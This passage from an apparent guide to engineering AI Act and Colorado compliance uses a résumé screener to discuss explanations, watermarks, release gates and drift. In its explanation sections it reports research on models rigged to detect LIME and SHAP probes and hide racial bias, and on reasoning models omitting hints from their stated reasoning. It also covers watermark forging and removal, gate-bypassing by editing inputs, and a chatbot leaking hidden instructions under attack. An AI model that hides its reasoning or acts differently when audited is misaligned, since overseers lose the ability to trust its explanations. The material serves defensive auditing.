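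*Compliance Cards* (Marino, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) makes compliance documents readable by a program. The provider fills in a card for the whole project, and suppliers fill in one for each dataset and model. Each card lists attributes with simple values, such as yes, no or a number. A program made of if-then rules reads all the cards together and predicts whether the project complies with the AI Act. It uses the project card to determine which rules apply to the other cards. For example, a dataset has to meet Article 10 if it is used in a hiring system, but not if it is used in a spam filter.

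The design suits products with many suppliers. Apple trained its OpenELM language model on four datasets, one of which combines 22 others, and no single person is likely to know enough to document them all. The analysis is also fast enough that a developer choosing between ten datasets could run it on each one before training anything.

The weakness is in the values. An invented entry and rule might look like this:

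```
dataset card:  examined_for_bias = yes
rule:          if the project is high-risk and examined_for_bias = no,
               report a failure
```

Any supplier who typed "yes" passes. The program checks only what the supplier declared, so it is useful for finding gaps, but its verdict is only as reliable as the declarations. The résumé company could require a link to evidence behind every "yes" and have someone open a random sample of the links. If one claim in ten is false, a sample of 30 will include at least one false claim about 96% of the time.

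### How a document goes stale

A document that is accurate when a manager signs it can be wrong a month later, usually because the screener has been retrained. Retraining can change the screener's recall while the instructions still give the old figure.

The company can prevent this by having a script write the figures into the document directly from the test results. The script also adds a hash, a short code calculated from the file of weights that changes if the file does. The release gate compares this hash with that of the model about to be released, and blocks the release if they differ.

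This control won't catch documentation that becomes outdated while the model stays the same. Suppose a customer reports that the screener misreads Polish diplomas. The weights and the hash haven't changed, but the list of known limits is now incomplete. Article 11 requires providers to keep the technical documentation up to date, so the company also needs whoever closes a complaint to record whether the documents have to change. It should also keep old versions of the documents, because an applicant's complaint will concern the version of the model that scored her.

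For the third question, the company could give the instructions to 20 recruiters who have never used the product and ask what they would do in particular cases, such as when an applicant uploads a scanned page. If 18 answer correctly, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of correct answers runs from 70% to 97%. A trial of that size can't prove that the instructions are clear, but it's an inexpensive way to find the paragraph that the other two misunderstood.

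### The duty to give reasons for refusing credit

Explaining a decision to one person is harder than describing a model in general. US lenders have had to explain individual decisions since the 1970s, so credit law has the most detailed rules. A lender that refuses an application must notify the applicant within 30 days and either give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, the lender can't give as a reason that she didn't meet its internal standards or that her credit score was too low. The 2026 amendment that removed disparate impact from the regulation left the duty to explain refusals in place.

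The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds detail that a developer can turn into checks. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender must not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

Choosing the principal reasons takes some arithmetic, even for a simple model. Suppose a lender adds up three factors. Credit use is the percentage of the applicant's credit limit that she has borrowed, and a recent inquiry is another lender's recent request to see her credit file.

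| Factor | Weight | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of applicants near the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use | −0.03 per percentage point | 70 | 40 | 35 |
| Account age | +0.10 per year | 2 | 8 | 14 |
| Recent inquiries | −0.40 each | 3 | 1 | 1 |

To see how much a factor cost her, the lender multiplies its weight by the difference between her value and the average:

```
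                  against all applicants        against those near the cut-off
credit use        −0.03 × (70 − 40) = −0.90     −0.03 × (70 − 35) = −1.05
account age        0.10 × (2 − 8)   = −0.60      0.10 × (2 − 14)  = −1.20
recent inquiries  −0.40 × (3 − 1)   = −0.80     −0.40 × (3 − 1)   = −0.80
```

For the same applicant and model, the main reason depends on the comparison group. It is credit use when the applicant is compared with all applicants, and account age when the applicant is compared with those near the cut-off. Account age was the least important of the three reasons in the first comparison.

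The commentary lets a lender compare a refused applicant either with applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum passing score, or with all applicants. It also allows any other method that gives substantially similar results to either. The first comparison seems closer to what a refused applicant wants to know, since it compares her with people who only just passed.

With three factors, the lender would probably list them all, so the choice of comparison would change only their order. That choice could determine whether a factor is listed at all when there are 15 factors and room for only four reasons. The lender should therefore write down its choice of comparison in advance, as with a pass mark.

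The reasons may be true but not help the applicant much. Her total is −3.1. If the minimum passing score is −0.1, paying off everything she owes would raise her total only to −1.0, and the lender would refuse her again. She would pass if she also had no recent inquiries. The commentary doesn't require the lender to tell her any of this. The lender can write "length of residence", for example, without adding that the period was too short.

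European law puts more weight on whether the person can understand the explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer after certain decisions based on high-risk systems, including hiring decisions.

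### Explaining a model that has no simple weights

The lender could get its reasons directly from three weights. The screener has too many interacting weights for that, so its developers would need an explanation method, a separate calculation that estimates how much each factor contributed. LIME, a common method, makes many small changes to an applicant's data and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. SHAP, which uses an idea from game theory, averages a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. If SHAP treats the factors as independent, it gives exactly the numbers above for the lender's linear score, but the lender still has to choose whom to compare the applicant with.

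When factors interact, reasonable methods can disagree even about the same comparison. Suppose another lender's model subtracts two points from applicants who have both high credit use and a new account, but nothing for either alone. It also subtracts 1.5 points for several recent inquiries. An applicant with all three problems loses 3.5 points, and methods can differ on how to divide that loss among the three.

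| Method | Credit use | Account age | Inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one problem and see how far the score rises | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Give one problem to someone who has none and see how far the score falls | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| SHAP | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

The inquiries are the smallest reason by the first method and the largest by the other two. Every row describes the model correctly.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and most had run into conflicting explanations in their work. They had no agreed way to choose between them and often relied on a favourite method or on intuition. That isn't good enough for a legal notice, because a lender could try several methods and send whichever reasons looked best.

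A worse problem is an explanation that is false. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a model that made decisions about criminal defendants based on their race. LIME and SHAP explain a model by testing it on artificial records, which look slightly different from real ones. The researchers added a component that recognised these records and applied a harmless rule to them, so the explanations pointed to irrelevant factors instead of race. A dishonest supplier could do the same, so an explanation that shows no sign of discrimination doesn't rule it out.

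Language models can write fluent reasons for their own answers, but those reasons may leave out what influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions and looking at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But the method is still useful, and the résumé company should run a similar test before it sends applicants a language model's explanation of the score it gave them.

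The company could, for example, make a copy of the screener with a known fault, such as a penalty for career breaks that has a larger effect than any other factor. It then generates reasons for 200 applicants who have career breaks and counts how often the penalty is listed first. If the method misses this planted fault, it can't be trusted to find unknown ones. A method that passes the test could still miss real faults, because they may be subtler.

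Rudin (2019) argues that developers should avoid the problem in high-stakes decisions by using models simple enough to read, which she says are often just as accurate on structured data. Résumés are free text, so this advice is harder to follow in hiring. As a compromise, a language model could extract facts, such as years of experience and licences held, and a short scorecard could add them up. The reasons would then come from the scorecard. Extraction errors would remain, but an applicant who reads "no forklift licence" could at least object that she has one.

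### Marking what a machine has generated

The screener's number isn't synthetic content, but if the next version uses a language model to write summaries of candidates, Article 50(2) of the AI Act will apply to the company as the provider of a system that generates text. Providers must mark the output of such systems in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect it as artificial. The marking has to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", as far as technically feasible. There are exceptions, for example for tools that only assist with standard editing.

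Deployers have a separate duty to clearly label deepfakes and AI-generated text published on matters of public interest (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). An invisible mark in a video file wouldn't satisfy this duty to viewers.

The code, published on 10 June 2026, is voluntary and sets out practical steps for both groups. In *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance. The first draft, from December 2025, called for providers to combine several kinds of marking because none was sufficient alone. For example, metadata, which is information stored alongside the content in a file, can carry a digital signature, but it is lost when someone takes a screenshot or copies the text.

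A watermark is part of the content, so it survives copying. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described a widely used design for text in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, a secret key divides the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, and the model favours green. A reader notices nothing, but software with the key can count. In 200 tokens of ordinary writing about 100 will be green. If 130 are, then:

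```
z = (green tokens − half of all tokens) / √(all tokens / 4)
  = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2
```

About one human-written text in 30,000 would have a z-score above 4 by chance. In a 100-token rejection email, the same 65% share of green tokens gives a z-score of only 3, so short texts can escape detection even when nobody has altered them. If somebody rewrites the text and the green share falls to 56%, the text must be more than 1,100 tokens long to reach a z-score of 4.

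Experiments show that paraphrasing text or regenerating an image can make its watermark harder to detect or remove it. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) ran watermarked text through a paraphrasing program, and detection fell from 100% to 57%, with the detector set to flag 1% of human texts by mistake. In a follow-up study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that the watermark was still detectable after people had thoroughly rewritten the text, but the detector needed 800 tokens on average. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added noise to watermarked pictures and had a generative model reconstruct them. This removed 93% to 99% of the marks made by one scheme, RivaGAN, while older attacks removed no more than 3%. Newer watermarks may resist these attacks, so there is reason to ask a supplier for results on its current version.

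A detected watermark can also be false. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev queried a watermarked model until they could imitate its hidden pattern. For less than $50, they could forge marks on other text or remove real ones, with an average success rate above 80%. An employer who treated a detected watermark as proof that an applicant had used AI to write her cover letter could be wrong because someone forged the mark or because the detector flagged the letter by chance. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a detector would wrongly flag 100 of 10,000 letters written without AI.

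The company could test its marking by generating 1,000 summaries and running the detector on the originals, copies pasted into emails, and paraphrased versions. A high pass mark makes sense for the first two. For paraphrases, the company should report the detection rate but promise little, since the Act requires robustness only as far as feasible.

### What changed in Colorado

These checks changed in Colorado when the legislature replaced a duty to prevent harm with duties to inform people. The state's broad 2024 AI law, which was due to take effect in June 2026, required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* explains that deployers could demonstrate that care by running a risk management programme in line with a federal framework.

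In April 2026, before the law had taken effect, Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that parts of it violated free speech and equal protection, and the Justice Department moved to join the case, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). On 14 May the governor signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which repealed the old provisions and replaced them with new ones from 1 January 2027.

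The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions about jobs, credit, housing and several other matters. If the résumé company starts selling to employers in Colorado, the company will be a developer under the law and the employers will be deployers. An employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool. If it rejects an applicant, it must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language within 30 days, and explain her rights. She can ask to correct inaccurate personal data, though not a score, and can have a person review the decision where that is commercially reasonable. The 2024 law already included notices and a way to challenge decisions, so the main change is what the new law removed.

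| The company's work | Under the 2024 law | Under SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing group outcomes | Evidence of the reasonable care that the law required | No express duty, but useful evidence in a discrimination case |
| Documents for employers | Intended uses, testing, data governance and risks | Intended and known harmful uses, categories of training data, known limits, and instructions for monitoring and human review |
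| Discrimination it discovers | Report to the attorney general | No duty to report |
| Information for rejection notices | Support for the employer's notices | Whatever the employer reasonably needs to write its notices |

The company must also notify employers of material updates. These include changes to a model's parameters or default settings that are likely to affect its output in a way that matters for its intended use. Many retrained versions would therefore qualify. The company must keep version numbers, change logs and copies of its notices for at least three years.

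Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) introduces the attorney general's draft rules of August 2026, which would require rejection notices to give the principal reasons for the outcome and developers to disclose their testing. The statute itself doesn't mention principal reasons. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) concludes that if a vendor can't produce the reasons behind an individual output, employers in Colorado won't be able to use its tool for employment decisions. The explanation method would then have to pass its own test before release.

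| Part | Rejection reasons in the résumé screener |
|---|---|
| Legal duty | Employers must describe an adverse decision and the tool's role in it, and the developer must supply the information they need (SB 26-189). The draft rules would add the principal reasons. |
| Interpretation | The principal reasons are the factors, four at most, that cost the applicant most against people just above the employer's cut-off. The company borrows this from credit law and chooses one explanation method in advance. |
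| Check | A script generates reasons for 500 rejected applicants. Engineers also run the method on a copy of the screener with a planted penalty. Thirty volunteers read sample notices and say which fact they would correct if it were wrong. |
| Pass mark | Every notice contains specific reasons. The planted penalty comes first in at least 95% of the cases it affects. At least 27 of the 30 volunteers name the right fact. |
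| Evidence | The notices, the method's settings, the model version, the volunteers' answers, and a signed note that separates the statute from the draft rules. |
| Response to failure | The release gate blocks sales for use in Colorado. Engineers change the method or simplify the model, and repeat the whole check. |

The human review is harder for the developer to test. Under the statute, the reviewer must have authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. The developer can use a control to confirm that the employer has named and trained a reviewer. The employer could test whether that person defers to the screener by including some applications with deliberately wrong scores in a training exercise and counting how many the reviewer corrects.

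The legal duties attached to the same screening tool can differ considerably from state to state. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares Colorado's law with California's rules, which take effect on the same day. California covers a tool only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, so a screening tool falls outside the rules if the recruiter understands its score, reviews it along with other relevant information and has the power to overrule it. Colorado's law can still cover a tool that only assists the recruiter.

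### Whether Colorado gave up too much

Business groups and advocacy groups were each divided over the new law. At a Senate committee hearing on 5 May, recorded in the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026), the state's ACLU and the Colorado Technology Association testified in support, while the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and Consumer Reports wanted amendments.

Supporters can argue that people gain rights they can use, and that companies will keep testing for discrimination anyway. Goodwin makes the second point in detail. In a discrimination case, the new law apportions fault between developer and deployer, and it voids contract terms that would shift liability for a party's own conduct. A résumé company that had never measured its impact ratios would struggle to argue that the employer was at fault. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation*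 (2026) presents the change as a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its real-world outcomes.

That last description is hard to accept, because SB 26-189 removed the 2024 law's duty to avoid discrimination, which was directly about outcomes. EPIC, a privacy group, objects to the removal of that duty and of compulsory impact assessments and risk management programmes. It also points out that individuals can't sue under the new law, which leaves enforcement to the attorney general. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, if he thinks it can be fixed.

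The critics are right about the limits of the notices. A rejected woman may receive accurate reasons, correct her data and get a careful human review without learning that the screener advances women at three-quarters of the men's rate, because no single applicant's notice contains that fact. Developers must also disclose only the limits they know of, which gives them a reason not to test. Liability under discrimination law gives them a reason to test, and so would the draft rule on disclosing tests. That pressure is probably enough for a vendor with large, cautious customers, but it is weaker for a small vendor that expects nobody to sue.

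A business group and a privacy group have both objected to the detailed rules. The revised draft of 6 October presumes that a tool materially influenced a decision if its output concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that this presumption confuses correlation with causation, because it covers a recruiter who reached the same view independently. He also objects to giving applicants their actual scores on request, because he says this could help people reverse-engineer a model. EPIC's Kara Williams told the October hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers continue to avoid responsibility.

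Crenshaw has a point about correlation, but the presumption is rebuttable, and only the employer could have evidence of how the recruiter decided. The résumé company can help produce that evidence by having the screener hide each score until the recruiter has read the résumé and recorded a first decision. The log will then show how often recruiters changed their decisions after seeing the score.

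## Running the checks at release and after each change

The résumé company now has five compliance patterns, covering logging, robustness, group outcomes, erasure requests and rejection reasons. Each relies on a release gate to block a model that fails its checks. The company retrains the screener every month, so somebody has to run all five sets of checks each time, and an engineer with a deadline may be tempted to skip one.

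### How a release gate works

Software companies usually release products through a pipeline, an automated series of steps that builds the software, tests it and delivers it to customers. A release gate is one of those steps. Engineers write its rule in a file that a program can evaluate, a practice known as policy as code. One such program is Open Policy Agent, which reads rules in a language called Rego. A simplified rule for group outcomes might look like this:

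```
default release := false

release if {
    input.tested_hash == input.release_hash
    input.lowest_ratio_bound >= 0.80
    input.largest_z <= 1.96
    input.pass_marks_signed < input.test_started
}
```

The first line blocks every release by default. A model gets through only if the engineers tested the same weights file they are about to release, the results meet the pass marks for group outcomes, and a manager signed those pass marks before the test began. If the test crashed and produced no ratio, the second condition isn't met, so the model stays blocked.

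The rule only compares numbers in an input file, so an engineer who can edit that file by hand can get any model through. The test scripts should therefore write the file themselves, on a machine that the model's developers can't change. The rule also needs protection, since someone can turn 0.80 into 0.70 by changing one digit. The company can require a second person to approve every edit to the rule's file and keep the file's full history.

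After each run, the gate stores the inputs, the result, the time, the versions of the model and the rule, and the legal provision behind the check. It should also store failed runs, since passing on the fourth attempt is much weaker evidence of compliance than passing on the first.

### Who may override a gate

Sometimes the company will have a good reason to release a model that a gate has blocked. For example, the current version might have a security hole, and the repaired version might fail a check because one small group has too few applicants. If nobody has the authority to override the gate, engineers will probably find a way around it that leaves no record.

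ETSI's technical specification TS 104 008, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), requires a named owner for each system, with the authority to commit resources and to accept or reduce risks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models divides responsibility further, into risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). That part of the code concerns models that pose systemic risks and doesn't apply to the résumé company. But the company could borrow the separation between owning a risk and providing assurance about it, because the person who signs an override shouldn't also review whether it was justified.

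Whether a manager may override a pass mark depends on where it came from. The company chose the 0.80 mark itself, so a manager can make an exception with written reasons. The six-month minimum for keeping logs comes from the AI Act, so nobody at the company can waive it. A manager also cannot accept the risk of unlawful discrimination on behalf of the applicants who would suffer it.

ETSI's specification is too loose about accepted risks. It states that a risk the company accepts is "not part of the assessment", so a company could in principle accept the risk of unequal outcomes and still report that its system conforms. When a manager overrides a failed check, the record should still show the failure, along with the manager's name, the reasons and the date the exception ends.

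### Forty-three checks for generative AI

*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) applies this approach to generative AI systems under Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. Its framework has 43 criteria in six modules. Each criterion passes or fails, and each run stores a record that an assessor can look up by article number.

| Module | Criteria | Articles | One thing it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
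| Data lineage | 7 | 10, 11, 53 | The maker of the underlying model has published a machine-readable summary of its training content. |
| Output monitoring | 5 | 10, 13 | Replies don't vary with the user's implied demographics. |
| Oversight hooks | 7 | 14 | Actions that can't be undone wait for a person's approval. |
| Robustness testing | 9 | 15 | The system resists enough simulated attacks. |
| Risk registry | 8 | 9 | A change in the system's reference documents triggers a new assessment. |
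| Audit logging | 7 | 12 | Every record names the article it relates to. |

The data lineage and risk registry modules run before release, robustness testing and output monitoring at the deployment gate, and the other two modules while the system is in use. Many of the criteria are controls. For instance, the data lineage check in the table confirms that a summary exists but not that it is accurate.

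For robustness, the framework calculates the pass mark from three numbers. The baseline is the pass rate that the provider claims in its technical documentation. The tolerance is how far a new version may fall below that claim, and the floor comes from the state of the art, such as a published benchmark. With a floor of 0.90, a baseline of 0.95 and a tolerance of 0.03:

```
mark = max( floor, baseline − tolerance )
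     = max( 0.90, 0.95 − 0.03 )
     = 0.92
```

The gate then checks that the measured pass rate reaches the mark and that the mark is at least as high as the floor. If software calculates the mark with this formula, the second check always passes, because the formula takes the larger of the floor and another number. It could only catch a mark that somebody typed in by hand.

The baseline is a bigger weakness. A provider that claims 0.91 instead of 0.95 lowers its mark from 0.92 to 0.90, so claiming less makes the test easier. The mark can also fall over time. If a new version passes with 0.92 and the provider updates its documentation to match, the next mark is 0.90, although nobody has decided to relax the standard. The provider should therefore keep the baseline from the version it first assessed. The floor limits how far the mark can fall, but the provider also picks the benchmark the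 floor is based on, and a general test of language models may have little to do with how well a credit chatbot resists attack.

Paul and Nandy respond to such objections by saying that the framework stores all three numbers with their sources, so an assessor can challenge them. This is an advantage over a mark with no stated reasons, provided somebody looks at the sources.

### Testing free text for bias

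A chatbot's answers have no selection rate, so the framework needs a different test for bias. It sends the same request many times and changes one detail that implies the user's age, income, region or nationality, or gender. Software then scores each reply on eight features:

- how positive the advice is
- whether it stresses caution or opportunity
- how much it hedges
- how strongly it recommends something
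- its reading level
- how many claims it makes per 100 tokens
- how often it adds a disclaimer or refuses
- how many explicit figures it gives

A significance test compares the groups on each feature, with a correction for running eight tests at once. The system passes if no feature differs significantly.

The test is practical because it needs no correct answer to compare the replies with. But, as with the significance test for selection rates, a provider can pass it by collecting too little data. Suppose the chatbot really adds a disclaimer to 40% of its replies to older users and 30% of its replies to younger ones. With 50 replies per group and the usual 5% level, the test would miss that difference about 95% of the time. With 1,000 per group, it would detect it about 97% of the time. The remedy is to set the largest acceptable difference in advance and require the confidence interval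 for the difference to stay within that limit, with "not enough data" as a possible result. The framework already records the size of each difference, so the change would be small.

The test can also fail a system that is behaving properly. Sensible advice about borrowing depends on the user's income, so a chatbot that warned a low-income user more strongly about a large loan might be working correctly. A significant difference should therefore go to a reviewer, as it does for the résumé screener.

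The eight features also measure the style of advice more than its content. If a chatbot quoted one user an interest rate of 6% and another 9%, both answers would get the same score for explicit figures. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the features don't capture every bias.

### What happened in two deployments

Paul and Nandy tried the framework on two systems and compared it with a manual audit by lawyers and engineers. The first system is a chatbot for regulated advice, which they class as high-risk under the Act's entry on creditworthiness. It answers 12,000 queries a day by retrieving passages from 84,000 documents and passing them to a language model. The second writes 3,500 marketing texts a day.

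| | Chatbot | Marketing system |
|---|---|---|
| Problems the manual audit found | 8 | 4 |
| Of those, problems the framework found | 8 | 4 |
| Hours for the manual audit | 72 | Not given |
| Hours with the framework | 18 | Not given |

People spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing the failures, so the framework mainly saved time on collecting evidence. Running all the checks before release adds about 45 minutes to the chatbot's pipeline.

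The chatbot's operators rebuilt its document collection three times in six weeks, and its error rate on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. If that rise applied to all its traffic, the chatbot would give about 470 more wrong answers a day. Nobody had reassessed the system, because the model's weights hadn't changed and the usual audit was quarterly.

The framework detected the first rebuild by comparing hashes of the document collection. A hash changes even when somebody corrects a typo, so it shows only that something is different. A team also needs the 500 questions, which show whether the difference matters.

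The checks also showed that a third of the 42,000 examples used to adapt the chatbot's model came from a contractor with no documented quality process. The marketing system's outputs carried no machine-readable mark, and its safety filter stopped 99.2% of openly harmful text but let through 34% of 150 subtly misleading claims.

Paul and Nandy accept that two systems are a small sample. The framework matched all 12 of the auditors' findings, which is encouraging, but if those findings were a random sample of the problems auditors catch, it could still miss up to 22% of such problems. The comparison also can't detect problems that both the auditors and the framework missed. The 18 hours cover only the audit, not the time spent writing 43 criteria and connecting them to the system.

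In 200 simulated attacks, the chatbot revealed its hidden instructions 23% of the time and gave prohibited advice 8% of the time. Paul and Nandy report that both figures "exceeded" the mark, which is hard to reconcile with the formula, because the mark is a minimum pass rate and the corresponding pass rates are 77% and 92%. With a mark of 0.92, the result for prohibited advice would just pass. A provider might reasonably find one successful attack in 12 unacceptable, but it would have to set a stricter mark for that kind of attack.

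The finding on human oversight is also less clear than it looks. Staff reviewed 50 of the chatbot's 12,000 daily answers, and the framework flagged this as far too few to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence. The number they need depends on what "detect" means:

```
to see at least one bad answer if 5% are bad:
    1 − 0.95^n ≥ 0.95                   →  n = 59

to estimate the share of bad answers within 5 points:
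    n = 384.16 / (1 + 383.16/12,000) ≈ 372.3  →  n = 373
```

Fifty reviews are slightly too few under the first meaning, since they have a 92% chance of including a bad answer when the rate is 5%, and much too few under the second. Finding at least one bad answer in 59 reviews doesn't show that the rate has reached 5%, because this would happen 45% of the time at a rate of 1%. A team should write down which meaning it intends before it decides how many reviewers to hire.

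*Governance-as-Code* also assumes that the high-risk rules apply from 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to December 2027 for systems like the chatbot. Paul and Nandy say three of their findings trigger penalties. Two of these, on human oversight and continuous risk management, concern duties that don't yet apply to the chatbot. The third, on the missing mark on generated content, concerns a duty that is now in force.

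### When a change needs a fresh assessment

Before a high-risk system reaches the market, its provider has to carry out a conformity assessment, the formal procedure for establishing that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider of a hiring system does this itself. It may have to repeat the assessment after retraining the system, swapping the underlying model or changing a cut-off.

The Act's test is whether the change is a "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a European think tank whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, sets out the definition. A change is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies its intended purpose. A substantially modified system counts as a new one, but under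 the EU's general guidance on product rules, the provider needn't repeat tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect.

CERRE works through several changes to a hiring tool. Applied to the résumé screener, the likely answers are these:

| Change | Is it substantial? |
|---|---|
| The company retrains the model on the latest applications of the same kind. | Probably not, if the initial assessment planned for retraining and the new version stays within its limits. |
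| An employer lowers the interview cut-off in the settings. | Probably not within the range the company assessed. Outside it, the answer is unclear. |
| An employer who used the screener for entry-level jobs starts using it for every job. | Unclear, because the purpose widens but stays within recruitment. |
| The company replaces the underlying language model, and accuracy changes a lot. | Probably, unless the initial assessment covered such a replacement. |
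| An employer also uses the screener to choose staff for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses videos. | Very likely. |

In the last case, the employer would become the provider of the modified system.

Paul and Nandy argue that rebuilding a chatbot's document collection falls below the Act's threshold for a substantial modification because the weights stay the same. That seems too narrow, since the definition doesn't mention weights. CERRE lists new data sources and revised instructions to a model among the changes that may affect compliance. If a rebuild doubles the error rate and nobody planned for it, an authority could well call the rebuild substantial. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on this in June 2026, so providers have to make the judgement with little official help.

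Small changes can also add up. Suppose each month's retraining lowers the screener's recall by half a percentage point, and the company's limit is a one-point drop from the previous version. Every release passes, but after a year recall has fallen from 70% to 64%. CERRE suggests that the European Commission's AI Office could consider requiring periodic reviews of whether small updates together amount to a substantial change. A provider can get much of the same protection by comparing each version with the one it originally assessed.

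A change to one system can affect another. In CERRE's example, a hospital uses one program to score patients' risk before surgery, and a second program uses that score to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. The supplier updates the first program within an approved plan, making it more accurate. The second program, though unchanged, may now work less well because it is set up for the old version's scores. For the same reason, anyone who builds on another company's model needs notice of updates.

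Engineers often release a new version to a few users first. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 separately allows such testing for high-risk systems, but requires a testing plan, registration and applicants' informed consent. If the company gave 5% of real applicants a score from its new model, an authority might treat that as deployment. Running the release checks on past applications is safer.

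### Getting changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets a manufacturer applying to sell a device that uses AI include a predetermined change control plan, which describes changes it plans to make later. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that the manufacturer can then make the changes in an authorised plan without submitting a new marketing application. The current version of the guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

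A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarises as the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. The résumé company could use the same structure for its monthly retraining:

| Part | The company's plan |
|---|---|
| Planned modification | Engineers retrain the same type of model on newer applications for occupations that the product already covers. They add no new kinds of data. |
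| Method | Every version goes through all the release gates. Its recall must also stay within two percentage points of the version in the initial assessment. |
| Impact assessment | Retraining could change outcomes for small groups, or teach the model to copy recruiters who were themselves following its old scores. The plan names the check that would detect each problem. |

This plan would help show that the initial assessment foresaw the retraining. But it would carry less weight than an American manufacturer's plan, because the FDA reviews and authorises those, while in the EU the résumé company would assess its own. CERRE observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A company could be tempted to include a vague entry such as "improvements to the model". An authority would have good grounds to reject that, since a provider can hardly claim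 to have foreseen a change it didn't describe.

### Assessing a system continuously

ETSI wrote TS 104 008 for systems that change too often for occasional audits. The provider translates its legal requirements into risks, metrics and thresholds, and records them in a machine-readable file that configures the assessment software. A new assessment starts on a schedule, whenever the provider deploys a new model, or after an event such as a fall in performance. If the results miss their thresholds, the provider has to revoke or adjust the system's conformity status.

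The specification includes safeguards that a simple gate may lack. The provider must justify each threshold based on the system's intended use, identify sources of uncertainty in its measurements, and set a period for keeping the results.

Following ETSI TS 104 008 creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because it isn't a harmonised standard. ETSI also acknowledges that the Act doesn't mandate continuous assessment, though ETSI expects future harmonised standards to require it.

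One of ETSI's worked examples also shows how a threshold can weaken a requirement. An assistant summarises customers' support tickets, and no readable personal data may appear in its answers or logs. The pass mark nevertheless allows personal data in up to 0.5% of them. The software finds it in 0.3% and reports the system as "conformant", citing the GDPR. In 10,000 answers, that would be 30 possible leaks. ETSI allows more than zero because detection tools raise false alarms. They do, but that is a reason for someone to check the 30 answers, and the example doesn't include that step.

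### Watching for drift

A model that screens applicants can get worse after release even if nobody modifies it, because the applicants change. Article 72 of the AI Act therefore requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's lifetime.

ETSI's other example uses the population stability index, a common measure of how far incoming data has moved away from the training data. It divides the data into categories and compares their shares:

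```
index = sum of (share now − share in training)
               × ln( share now / share in training )
```

Suppose warehouse jobs made up 50% of the screener's training applications, office jobs 30% and driving jobs 20%. A year later the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%:

```
warehouse:  (0.30 − 0.50) × ln(0.30/0.50) ≈ 0.10
office:     (0.30 − 0.30) × ln(0.30/0.30) = 0
driving:    (0.40 − 0.20) × ln(0.40/0.20) ≈ 0.14
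index                                     ≈ 0.24
```

ETSI cites a rule of thumb that an index below 0.1 indicates stability and one above 0.25 indicates major drift. The alarm in ETSI's example goes off above 0.20, so the screener would trigger it.

The index can miss changes that matter greatly to a small group. If the share of applicants with foreign degrees rises from 1% to 4%, the index is only about 0.04, although four times as many people now depend on how the model reads those degrees. A large shift can also be harmless, such as one towards driving jobs that the screener handles well. The company should use the index to decide when to run its other tests, and should keep a separate count for each small group.

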